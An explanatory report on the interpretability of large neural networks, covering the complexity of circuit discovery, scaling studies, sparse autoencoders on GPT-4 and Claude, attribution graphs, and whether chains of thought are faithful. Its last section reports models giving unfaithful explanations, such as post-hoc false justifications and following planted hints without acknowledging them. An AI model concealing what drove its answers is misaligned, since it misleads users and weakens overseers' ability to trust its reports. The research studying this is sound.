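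These results concern the type of model more than its size. The hardness proofs for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers, so making a network shallow does not avoid the problem. In a finer analysis, Barceló and colleagues find that depth does matter. For example, given limits on the weights and an unproved assumption about complexity classes, the minimum-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. This gives theoretical support to the idea that deeper networks are harder to explain, but it concerns the number of layers, not parameters.

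*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis from inputs to circuits. One problem is to find, for a given network and input, a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is off, or to report that no such set exists. This too is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem moves up to the harder class Σ₂ᵖ. The difficulty remains even when the number of layers is limited, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

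### Why the worst case may not matter

A problem is NP-complete because of its hardest cases, and trained networks may not be among them. Some of Barceló and colleagues' proofs rely on networks built to carry out arbitrary logical formulas. For example, a unit with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it acts as "not". A network built from units like this can encode a very difficult logic puzzle, whereas MobileNetV2 learned from photographs. Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

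Computers also solve many NP-complete problems well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show that a program can translate the search for a circuit on one input into a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist.

Another option is to look for a circuit that meets a weaker standard. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit "quasi-minimal" if it reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary to it. Any number of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Such a circuit is easy to find. If the label changes as MobileNetV2's channels are switched off one by one until none is left, the channels still on just before the change form a working circuit, and the next channel switched off is necessary to it. A search that repeatedly halves the list would find such a point in about 15 runs.

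A popular automatic method tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this method sometimes gives interesting results because it suits this easier problem. That would also explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

Finally, the amount of computation can depend on the size of the part under study instead of the size of the network. Testing whether an answer stays the same after removing any combination of 20 chosen neurons takes about a million runs, whether the network has a thousand other neurons or a billion, although each run takes longer in the larger network. If the usual assumptions hold, the theory rules out a fast method that always finds the best explanation, but it still allows many useful partial explanations.

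### Whether effort keeps pace

In the 2023 post *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Nanda described studying one skill in a 70-billion-parameter model as a "many month manual slog". If every behaviour took a team that long, people would fall further behind with each new model. Barez and colleagues think methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities.

But much of the work of explaining networks no longer needs people. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel, 2024) introduced a way to score how interpretable each unit of an image network is without human judges, and language models can now write descriptions of neurons. Researchers can therefore do more of this work as computing power grows, and it has grown quickly.

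Larger networks also take more computation to study. One simple test is to switch off each unit in turn and record the effect. For a given token, only the neurons in Kimi K3's selected and shared experts can affect the output, but there are still about 5 million of them, 300 times as many as MobileNetV2 has channels. Each run also takes about 350 times as much arithmetic, so the whole test takes roughly 100,000 times as much.

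Researchers can avoid most of those runs. Apart from an overall scaling, a language model's final scores are a sum of contributions from its components, so researchers can measure what each component adds directly in a single run. To include indirect effects, they can use calculus to estimate the effect of changing each component. According to Naseem, this approximation is efficient but less precise than making the changes.

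Human attention is harder to expand. Nobody could read 253 million descriptions of neurons, however accurate, so a person or program has to select the few relevant to a question. People also have to decide whether to trust the selection.

The conclusion of the argument from scale depends heavily on whether the effort put into explaining networks grows with their size. If effort stays fixed, the explained share shrinks as networks grow. If automated effort grows as fast as the number of units, the share can stay the same, but the number of unexplained units still rises. Explaining 90 percent of the units would leave about 1,700 channels unexplained in MobileNetV2 and 25 million expert neurons unexplained in Kimi K3. A constant share might satisfy a scientist who wants a general picture of the model, but an auditor looking for one hidden fault would have far more places left to search.

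### Chinchilla and the image networks

Larger networks would be easier to explain if they were tidier inside, and researchers can check whether they are by applying the same method to networks of different sizes. In one of two early attempts from 2023, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, using methods that researchers had mostly tried on much smaller models. One well-known earlier study used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

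One study examined how Chinchilla picks the letter for its answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer, which is a separate skill. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68 percent of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters did so 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, although it did somewhat better (32 percent) when it was scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters.

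Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, which select earlier positions in the text and copy information from them. Counted individually, its attention heads and feed-forward networks (one per layer) make 5,200 components. Over 128 questions, only 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward networks) supplied 80 percent of the direct push towards the right letter, so the large model was quite manageable in this respect.

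Working out what those components did was harder. Some heads attended to the letter beside the correct answer and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these heads' signals to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and found that the signals partly represented "the nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, position in the list explained only part of what the heads did. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

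Nanda, a co-author of the Chinchilla study, guesses that such circuits are "just pretty messy at all scales". A model that can combine "second in the list" with "labelled B" need not rely on a single clue. The study can't settle whether size makes circuits messier, because the smaller versions lack the skill and can't serve as a comparison.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine image networks and found that neither model size nor training set size had a detectable effect on how well people could interpret individual units. This gives no support to the hope that units become clearer as networks grow, but it also counts against the idea that they become more obscure. The study covered only single units, so the way units combine could still become more complicated in larger networks.

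### Heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5

A more recent comparison suggests that design matters more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) studied three language models from each of two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In Pythia, each attention head computes its own "keys", which determine which tokens it attends to, and its own "values", which determine what information it copies from them. In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share keys and values to save memory, an arrangement called grouped query attention.

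Venkatesh asked the models to complete simple facts, such as "The capital of France is", and switched off attention heads, starting with the most important, until accuracy had fallen by 80 percent. One version of the test used only facts that every model in the family knew, and the other used all the facts that the model being tested knew.

| Model | Attention heads | Ablations needed, shared facts | Ablations needed, model's own facts |
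|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 1 |

Breaking recall of the shared facts took 50 to 135 ablations in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. (For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper's text gives eight, contradicting its table.) Two other tests showed smaller gaps in the same direction. In one, the model had to work out who receives a mango in a sentence about Mary and John, which took two to five ablations to break in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. In the other, it had to copy from a repeated sequence, which took more than 20 in Pythia and two to six in Qwen2.5.

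Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, but concedes that the families also differ in their training data, training recipe and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The tasks differed too, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. A fair test would require training two models that are identical except that one has shared keys and values.

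The counts are also hard to compare. Switching off one set of shared values in Qwen2.5 disrupts all six or seven heads that use it. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for facts are in the first layer. Removing all attention from that layer eliminated 97 percent of one model's accuracy and 93 percent of the other's. Every later layer depends on the first, so this ablation may have damaged the model's processing of text in general. The first layer was also critical for the sentences about Mary and John, which is consistent with general damage. Venkatesh also switched off a random head in a middle layer and saw no harm, but that does not rule out general damage from ablating the first layer. Testing whether the model could still process unrelated text would be a better check.

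Comparisons within a family avoid some of these problems, and they show no steady rise with size. On the shared facts, breaking recall required ablating 94 percent of the heads in the smallest Pythia model, 13 percent in the middle one and 9 percent in the largest. The repeated-sequence test gives weak evidence of the opposite trend, with 22 ablations for Pythia-1.4B and 28 for Pythia-6.9B. The measure is also unstable, and the largest Pythia model's count drops from 93 to 4 when the set of facts changes. Finding the head whose ablation breaks a behaviour only locates the behaviour. The Chinchilla study found the target components, but they were still not fully understood.

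### Networks trained to be explained

All these comparisons concern networks that nobody trained to be understandable. Madsen and colleagues, of the company Guide Labs, changed the training instead. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a "concept module" just before its output. The module represents the model's internal state as a combination of concepts. More than 33,000 of these are known concepts, with names and descriptions, and a program labelled the training text to show where they occur. The module also has unknown concepts, which the model develops for itself, and a remainder for whatever is left over. Each possible next token's score is then an exact sum:

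score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The researchers trained smaller models of two types, using amounts of computing power that spanned a factor of about a thousand, and measured four things:

- how accurately the model detects the known concepts in new text;
- how little the known and unknown concepts overlap, measured by their correlation;
- how much of the score comes from concepts instead of the remainder;
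- how well the tokens that a known concept favours match its name, as rated from 1 to 5 by a language model.

All four measures improved with computing power in both types of model, and computing power alone explained between 49 and 75 percent of their variation. The loss in ability seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

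This is the best evidence that growth can bring simplifying structure, but the trend does not isolate size, because more computing power can mean a larger model, more training text or both. The concept module also took up about 89 percent of a model with 10 million parameters, compared with 4 percent of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say this made the smallest models predict text worse than they otherwise would. It may also have made their concepts worse, which would exaggerate the improvement.

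It is also doubtful that the four measures capture what an inspector needs. Training directly rewards the model for detecting concepts, keeping the two kinds apart and shrinking the remainder, so improvement on the first three measures mainly shows that models with more computing power get better at what their developers train them to do. The match between tokens and names is more informative because training does not reward it directly, but it depends on another language model's judgement.

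The third measure can be high even when the explanation is poor, because it counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. If known concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, unknown concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the measure is (1 + 8)/10 = 90 percent, although only 10 percent of the score comes from concepts that were named before training. An inspector would still have to work out what the unknown concepts mean, which is the same problem as interpreting a network's units.

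An inspector can test the known concepts. Madsen and colleagues can strengthen or weaken a concept while the model is running and change what it writes, so the concepts affect the output and aren't just labels added afterwards. But the exact sum covers only the last step, just as Grad-CAM's map covers only MobileNetV2's final layer. An inspector could learn that a concept such as "medical advice" made a word more likely, but to find out why the model had activated that concept, they would have to study the layers before the module. None of the four measures tracks how easy those layers are to understand.

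## How much of GPT-4 and other large models has been explained from the inside

Few large models have a built-in concept module like Steerling-8B's, so researchers have to look for features in GPT-4 and most others after training. In 2024 OpenAI extracted 16 million features from one point in GPT-4, and Anthropic looked for up to 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, but both companies thought they had missed far more. A list of features also doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. When Anthropic's researchers tried to trace those steps in 2025, they got a satisfying account for about a quarter of their prompts.

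### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, the second network that researchers train to unmix features, here takes in the list of numbers that a transformer's blocks pass along for each token. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature. Its second half, the decoder, uses the active features to rebuild the original list:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the original list x. The z's are the features' activations, the d's are their directions, and b is a constant. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Training adjusts both halves so that x̂ comes close to x while few features are active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet by minimising, on average,

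|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

where each direction has length 1 and λ sets the penalty for activity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty for GPT-4, because it shrinks all the activations, including those that ought to be large. Their encoder keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The superposition example, in which two channels carried five features, can show how this works. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five directions correctly and keeps only the largest activation. For each feature, the encoder multiplies each channel by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. A photograph of a lake puts the channels at −1.62 and 1.18, and a photograph of a wet dog puts them at 0.19 and 0.59.

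| Feature | Direction | Activation for the lake | Activation for the wet dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1.00, 0.00) | −1.62 | 0.19 |
| Wheel | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Water | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2.01 | 0.19 |
| Leaves | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| Writing | (0.31, −0.95) | −1.62 | −0.50 |

For the lake, the encoder keeps water at 2.01, and the decoder returns (−1.63, 1.19), which is almost exactly right. For the wet dog, the encoder keeps a wheel at 0.62, and the decoder returns the original pair, (0.19, 0.59), even though the photograph contains no wheel. The version with a penalty would also favor this wrong answer, because the penalty is only 0.62λ for the wheel but 2λ for the true answer, fur and water at 1 each. Such exact coincidences should be much rarer in a large model, which has thousands of numbers per token, but a good reconstruction still doesn't prove that the features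 are right.

### Labelling features and testing the labels

An autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

OpenAI first automated this kind of labelling for neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then simulated each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the explanation was scored on how well the simulated activations matched the real ones. More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The 1.7 percent often quoted from this work presumably rests on a lower threshold. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that people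 wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

The research group EleutherAI later estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open-weight model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A high score shows what a neuron or feature responds to, but not what it does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could get the same label whether it makes the model capitalize the next word or counts sentences.

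Templeton and colleagues tested some of their labels more thoroughly. One feature activated when a variable name in a Python program was misspelled as "rihgt". It also activated for the same mistake in two other programming languages and for division by zero, but not for "rihgt" in an English sentence, so "typing mistake" would have been the wrong label. The researchers then set the feature to three times its normal maximum while Claude read a correct program, and Claude wrote an error message. When they gave the feature a strongly negative value on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. The label "errors in code" therefore describes both what activates the feature and how it affects Claude's output.

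### Sixteen million features from GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They expected the model to represent many features at that point without yet specialising in choosing the next token. About 7 percent of the autoencoder's 16 million features were "dead", meaning they never activated in 10 million tokens. Without precautions, up to 90 percent of an autoencoder's features could be dead. One of the clearer features responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

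The researchers had no list of GPT-4's true features to compare with the ones they found, so they used indirect checks. In one, they collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as classifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for a single feature that could predict the answer. The autoencoders' features did better than single channels of GPT-4, and they improved as training went on, although training never rewarded them for it. This check is limited because people chose the 61 tasks, and GPT-4 may use different categories.

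Another check was to switch features off one at a time. In a small version of GPT-2, switching off a feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the possible tokens, while switching off one raw channel affected about 60 percent. The features therefore had more specific effects, which are easier to describe.

The most informative test replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much computing power. The autoencoder looks nearly perfect by another measure, because its reconstruction avoids 98.2 percent of the damage that replacing the activations with zeros does to the predictions. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with computing power, since even a very poor reconstruction does much better than zeros.

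Neither figure measures how much of GPT-4 anyone understood. Prediction error falls slowly as computing power grows, so a small increase in error can correspond to a large loss of computing power. The test also gives the autoencoder full credit for its many features that nobody can interpret. Gao and colleagues concede that a large fraction of the features' activations, especially in GPT-4, still seemed to mix several meanings.

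A stricter test is to simulate each feature from its explanation and measure how well the model performs with the simulated features. Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, using simple token patterns as explanations. These explained more of the model than pairs of neighbouring words would, though that is a weak baseline.

OpenAI published a viewer that let outsiders browse the GPT-4 features, but they could not switch the features off because they never had access to GPT-4's activations. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model, so the work is now a historical record.

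### What the features leave out

Anthropic's largest autoencoder could represent about 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of them activated at least once in a sample of text. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in Claude's activations.

The other 35 percent is hard to identify. Some of it probably comes from features the autoencoder missed. Gao and colleagues found that even much larger autoencoders for GPT-4 would apparently leave some error, and they suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise. If so, even a complete list of features would not reach 100 percent.

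Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps more concretely by checking which London boroughs had features. Claude could name every borough when asked, but they found features for only about 60 percent. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept became more likely than not to have one when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, the threshold is about one appearance in every 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion live features to reach the same odds.

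Claude may still represent a borough that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City, but someone searching the list of features for that city would not find it.

Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of how many features Claude has in total, but they think the number is probably orders of magnitude higher than the number they found. They also think that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. At EleutherAI's rate, labelling a trillion features would cost about $870 million, not including the work of reading and checking the labels.

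### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Even a complete list of features would not show how the model computes each one or what it does with them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Claude completed one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might have identified Texas first and then recalled its capital.

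To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which substitutes for the model's feed-forward networks. It learns to predict the networks' outputs from their inputs, whereas an autoencoder learns to rebuild its own input. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

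For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. This test used tokens that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the substitute and the original differ. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the others. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

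With the corrections and attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. An earlier feature contributes

contribution = a × w

where a is its activation and w is the total weight of the direct routes from it to the later feature. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards a "Texas" feature, it contributes 3 to that feature's input.

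Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the least influential parts, typically keeping a tenth of the features and corrections while still explaining about 80 percent of the behaviour the full graph explained. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then read the features, label them, and group similar ones by hand.

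For the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these led to "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude seems to have used both the two steps and a shortcut. One late feature made "Austin" less likely, and the researchers are not sure why.

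A graph describes only the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their account on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

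The last result would be hard to explain if Claude had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin. It is also better evidence than the changes in other features, because the intervention guarantees some of those changes.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They chose the published cases from these successes, and even there they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

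The graphs also leave out part of the computation by design. The corrections have no interpretation, and because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. In the earlier study of Chinchilla, most of the important components were attention heads. A graph of this kind could show what those heads copied, but not why they attended to the letter beside the right answer.

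According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one output token. At one to two hours per token, a 300-token answer would take one person seven to fifteen weeks of full-time work, if the method succeeded every time. Many of those tokens would be routine and need little attention, but someone would have to identify them.

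### Automatic graphs and descriptions in plain language

Researchers have since tried to use language models to automate much of this work. *ADAG* (2026) presents a method that groups the features in a graph and labels the groups automatically. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, altering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left the model with a 53 percent probability of answering "Austin" and 22 percent of answering "Oklahoma". Altering a group labelled "capital city first token" gave "Texas" a 93 percent probability. Both effects fit the two steps that Anthropic's researchers worked out by hand in Claude. But some labels, such as "Huntington state names", are hard to connect with the question, and altering the group with that label left "Austin" at 96 percent.

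An accurate label can also be misleading. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model labelled one feature in the Dallas graph "capital (economics)" because the feature activates on the word "capital" in passages about loans and finance. The label fits those passages, but the prompt isn't about finance. Perhaps the feature responds to the word before the model has resolved its meaning. We can't tell from the label alone whether the feature matters to the answer.

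Other methods skip the list of features and put the activations into words directly. Barez and colleagues cover several of them in their survey:

- the logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, to see which next tokens that layer already favours;
- Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate prompt and has the same model describe it;
- LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations.

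A person can read a sentence much faster than an attribution graph, so these methods could save a lot of labour, but they also make mistakes harder to notice. Given an activation from the Dallas prompt, a describing model might output "thinking about Texas" because the activation represents Texas, or because the model detected Dallas and inferred Texas from it. One way to tell is to use the description to predict the effect of an intervention and then carry it out, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. This check takes time, which reduces the saving.

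Cammarata and his colleagues can describe most of the neurons they sampled in recent Qwen models, but Barez and colleagues are cautious about the field as a whole. They write that people do not understand how neural networks work and cannot reliably control what they do. They think it is unclear whether current methods for looking inside models can deal with the most serious failures that tests of behaviour miss. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk.

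### Disputes about the features

Some critics think feature labels are much too specific. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature whose strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, so its name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had reported that weaker activations include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They answer that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones probably mean little. This is a reasonable defence of the name as a summary of the feature's main effect, but weak activation still doesn't show that the model is representing the bridge.

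Labels can also be too broad. One neuron in the 2023 project activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every use of "stop" received a high score. Explanations gained points for covering cases where the neuron was active but lost too few for covering cases where it wasn't. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. They measured both kinds of error, but only with simple token patterns, because having GPT-4 simulate enough inactive cases was too expensive.

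The features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. Training starts from random numbers, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, and Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failure modes. The features also vary with the autoencoder's size. Anthropic's smallest autoencoder for Claude had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger ones also had a nearby group of earthquake features that the smallest lacked.

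Some of this variation is harmless, since a broad feature and several narrow ones can describe the same activations correctly. The number of features is a poor guide to how many concepts a model has, though, and failing to find a feature for a concept in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept. Interventions partly address this problem. Swapping the Texas features changed Claude's answer, and that result holds even if another training run would have divided the concept of Texas into different features. But researchers have tested only a tiny fraction of the millions of features this way.

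Simpler tools may sometimes work as well. The simplest is to read the model's own neurons, without training a second network. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that a language model could explain the features significantly better. For 82 percent of the features they sampled, no neuron earlier in the model had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder was not just rediscovering neurons. The newer work on Qwen suggests that better labelling might narrow the gap. Ameisen and colleagues accept that researchers can learn something useful from attribution graphs built from neurons, though they think their transcoders make circuits clear enough to justify the extra work.

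Another simple tool is a linear probe, which looks for one chosen concept. To build the most basic kind, a researcher averages the model's activations on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. Templeton and colleagues tried this with the few examples they had used to pick out some of their features. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases could not use them to change Claude's behaviour as intended. They caution that this is weak evidence about probes built from more data. A researcher who knows what to look for and has plenty of labelled examples may not need an autoencoder, which is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In one test in which Claude claimed to have forgotten a word, for example, the researchers found a feature for internal conflict that they might not have thought to search for.

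## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Asking a language model to explain its answer is faster than reading an attribution graph, which can take an hour or two per token. Many current models also write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. But both the explanation and the reasoning are output from the same network, and they can sound convincing without describing the computation behind the answer.

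Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, can influence the answer because the model processes all the text so far each time it produces a token. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. Even a chain of thought conveys only a small part of the model's computation, which happens in its activations.

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the answer. If a model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode but wrote that the income was too low, its explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Researchers can use attribution graphs to check faithfulness on short prompts, but for most text they rely on indirect tests.

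### GPT-4's explanations of its own answers

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. In fact, 13 × 745 is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime. When researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 said no.

The example comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 answered 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. It began with "yes" or "no" about 96 percent of the time and was right only 17 percent of the time. The low score may partly reflect a tendency to favour one answer, because every question in a set had the same correct answer. GPT-4 wrote a justification after each wrong answer, but it rejected 87 percent of its own false claims when the researchers presented them in a new conversation. It produced the factorisation of 9,677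 after giving its answer, so the factorisation can't have been the reason for that answer. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) reports the same pattern with questions about computer code, which GPT-4 almost always answered before giving its reasons.

An explanation can also be true and still mislead people about the model. GPT-4 said that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in a mostly Muslim country seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find there. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had people use GPT-4's explanations to predict its answers to related yes-or-no questions. The predictions were right 84 percent of the time when GPT-4 had explained itself after answering and 81 percent when it had reasoned first, compared with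 50 percent for guessing. How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted other answers.

Contradictions like this show that readers couldn't safely generalise from GPT-4's explanation, but they don't prove that the explanation was unfaithful. GPT-4 may have used the fact about pork for the sandwich and something else for the pork belly. GPT-4's explanations were about six percentage points more accurate in this sense than GPT-3.5's, though the two models differed in many ways besides size. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model to meet the same standard by rewarding it when its general description of its behaviour predicts what it does with a specific request.

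### Planting a hint

Researchers can also deliberately influence an answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed authority, and found that models often followed the cues while giving other reasons in their chains of thought.

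In the current version of the test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint caused the change and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

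Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of those cases. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 percent, nearly double its rate in the earlier test. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference. The model may also have changed, and the two experiments may have counted acknowledgements differently.

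Young's own results depend heavily on the counting method. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
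| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| A data label gives this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79% | 88% |

The gap for the professor probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion but then argues for the answer on other grounds. Whether such reasoning counts as faithful depends on how strictly one reads "names what in fact produced the output".

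Whether readers see the hint mentioned also depends on which part of the text the company shows them. By a rough keyword count, about 88 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 29 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a final answer is usually a short summary, which could explain part of the gap.

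Young found no strong link between a model's size and how often it acknowledged the hint, since the number of active parameters explained only 7 percent of the variation between models. The link with total parameters is stronger. On a logarithmic scale, they explain about 55 percent of the variation among the eleven models whose total size is known (ByteDance has not disclosed the size of the twelfth), with larger models acknowledging hints more often. The five models with more than 100 billion parameters acknowledged the hint in 73 to 90 percent of cases, and the six with 32 billion or fewer did so in 56 to 81 percent. One would expect the opposite if larger models hid more of their reasoning. However, the models come from eight developers with different training methods, and two models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56 and 81 percent.

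### Changing the reasoning

Hint tests show whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a particular influence. Researchers alter the reasoning to find out whether the answer depends on it at all. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports such tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30 percent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent and chose 4.67 percent from the list.

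How much the model depended on its written reasoning varied by task. Writing out the reasoning changed its answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model more tokens to compute with but no content, accuracy did not improve. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which counts against the idea that the wording contained a hidden code.

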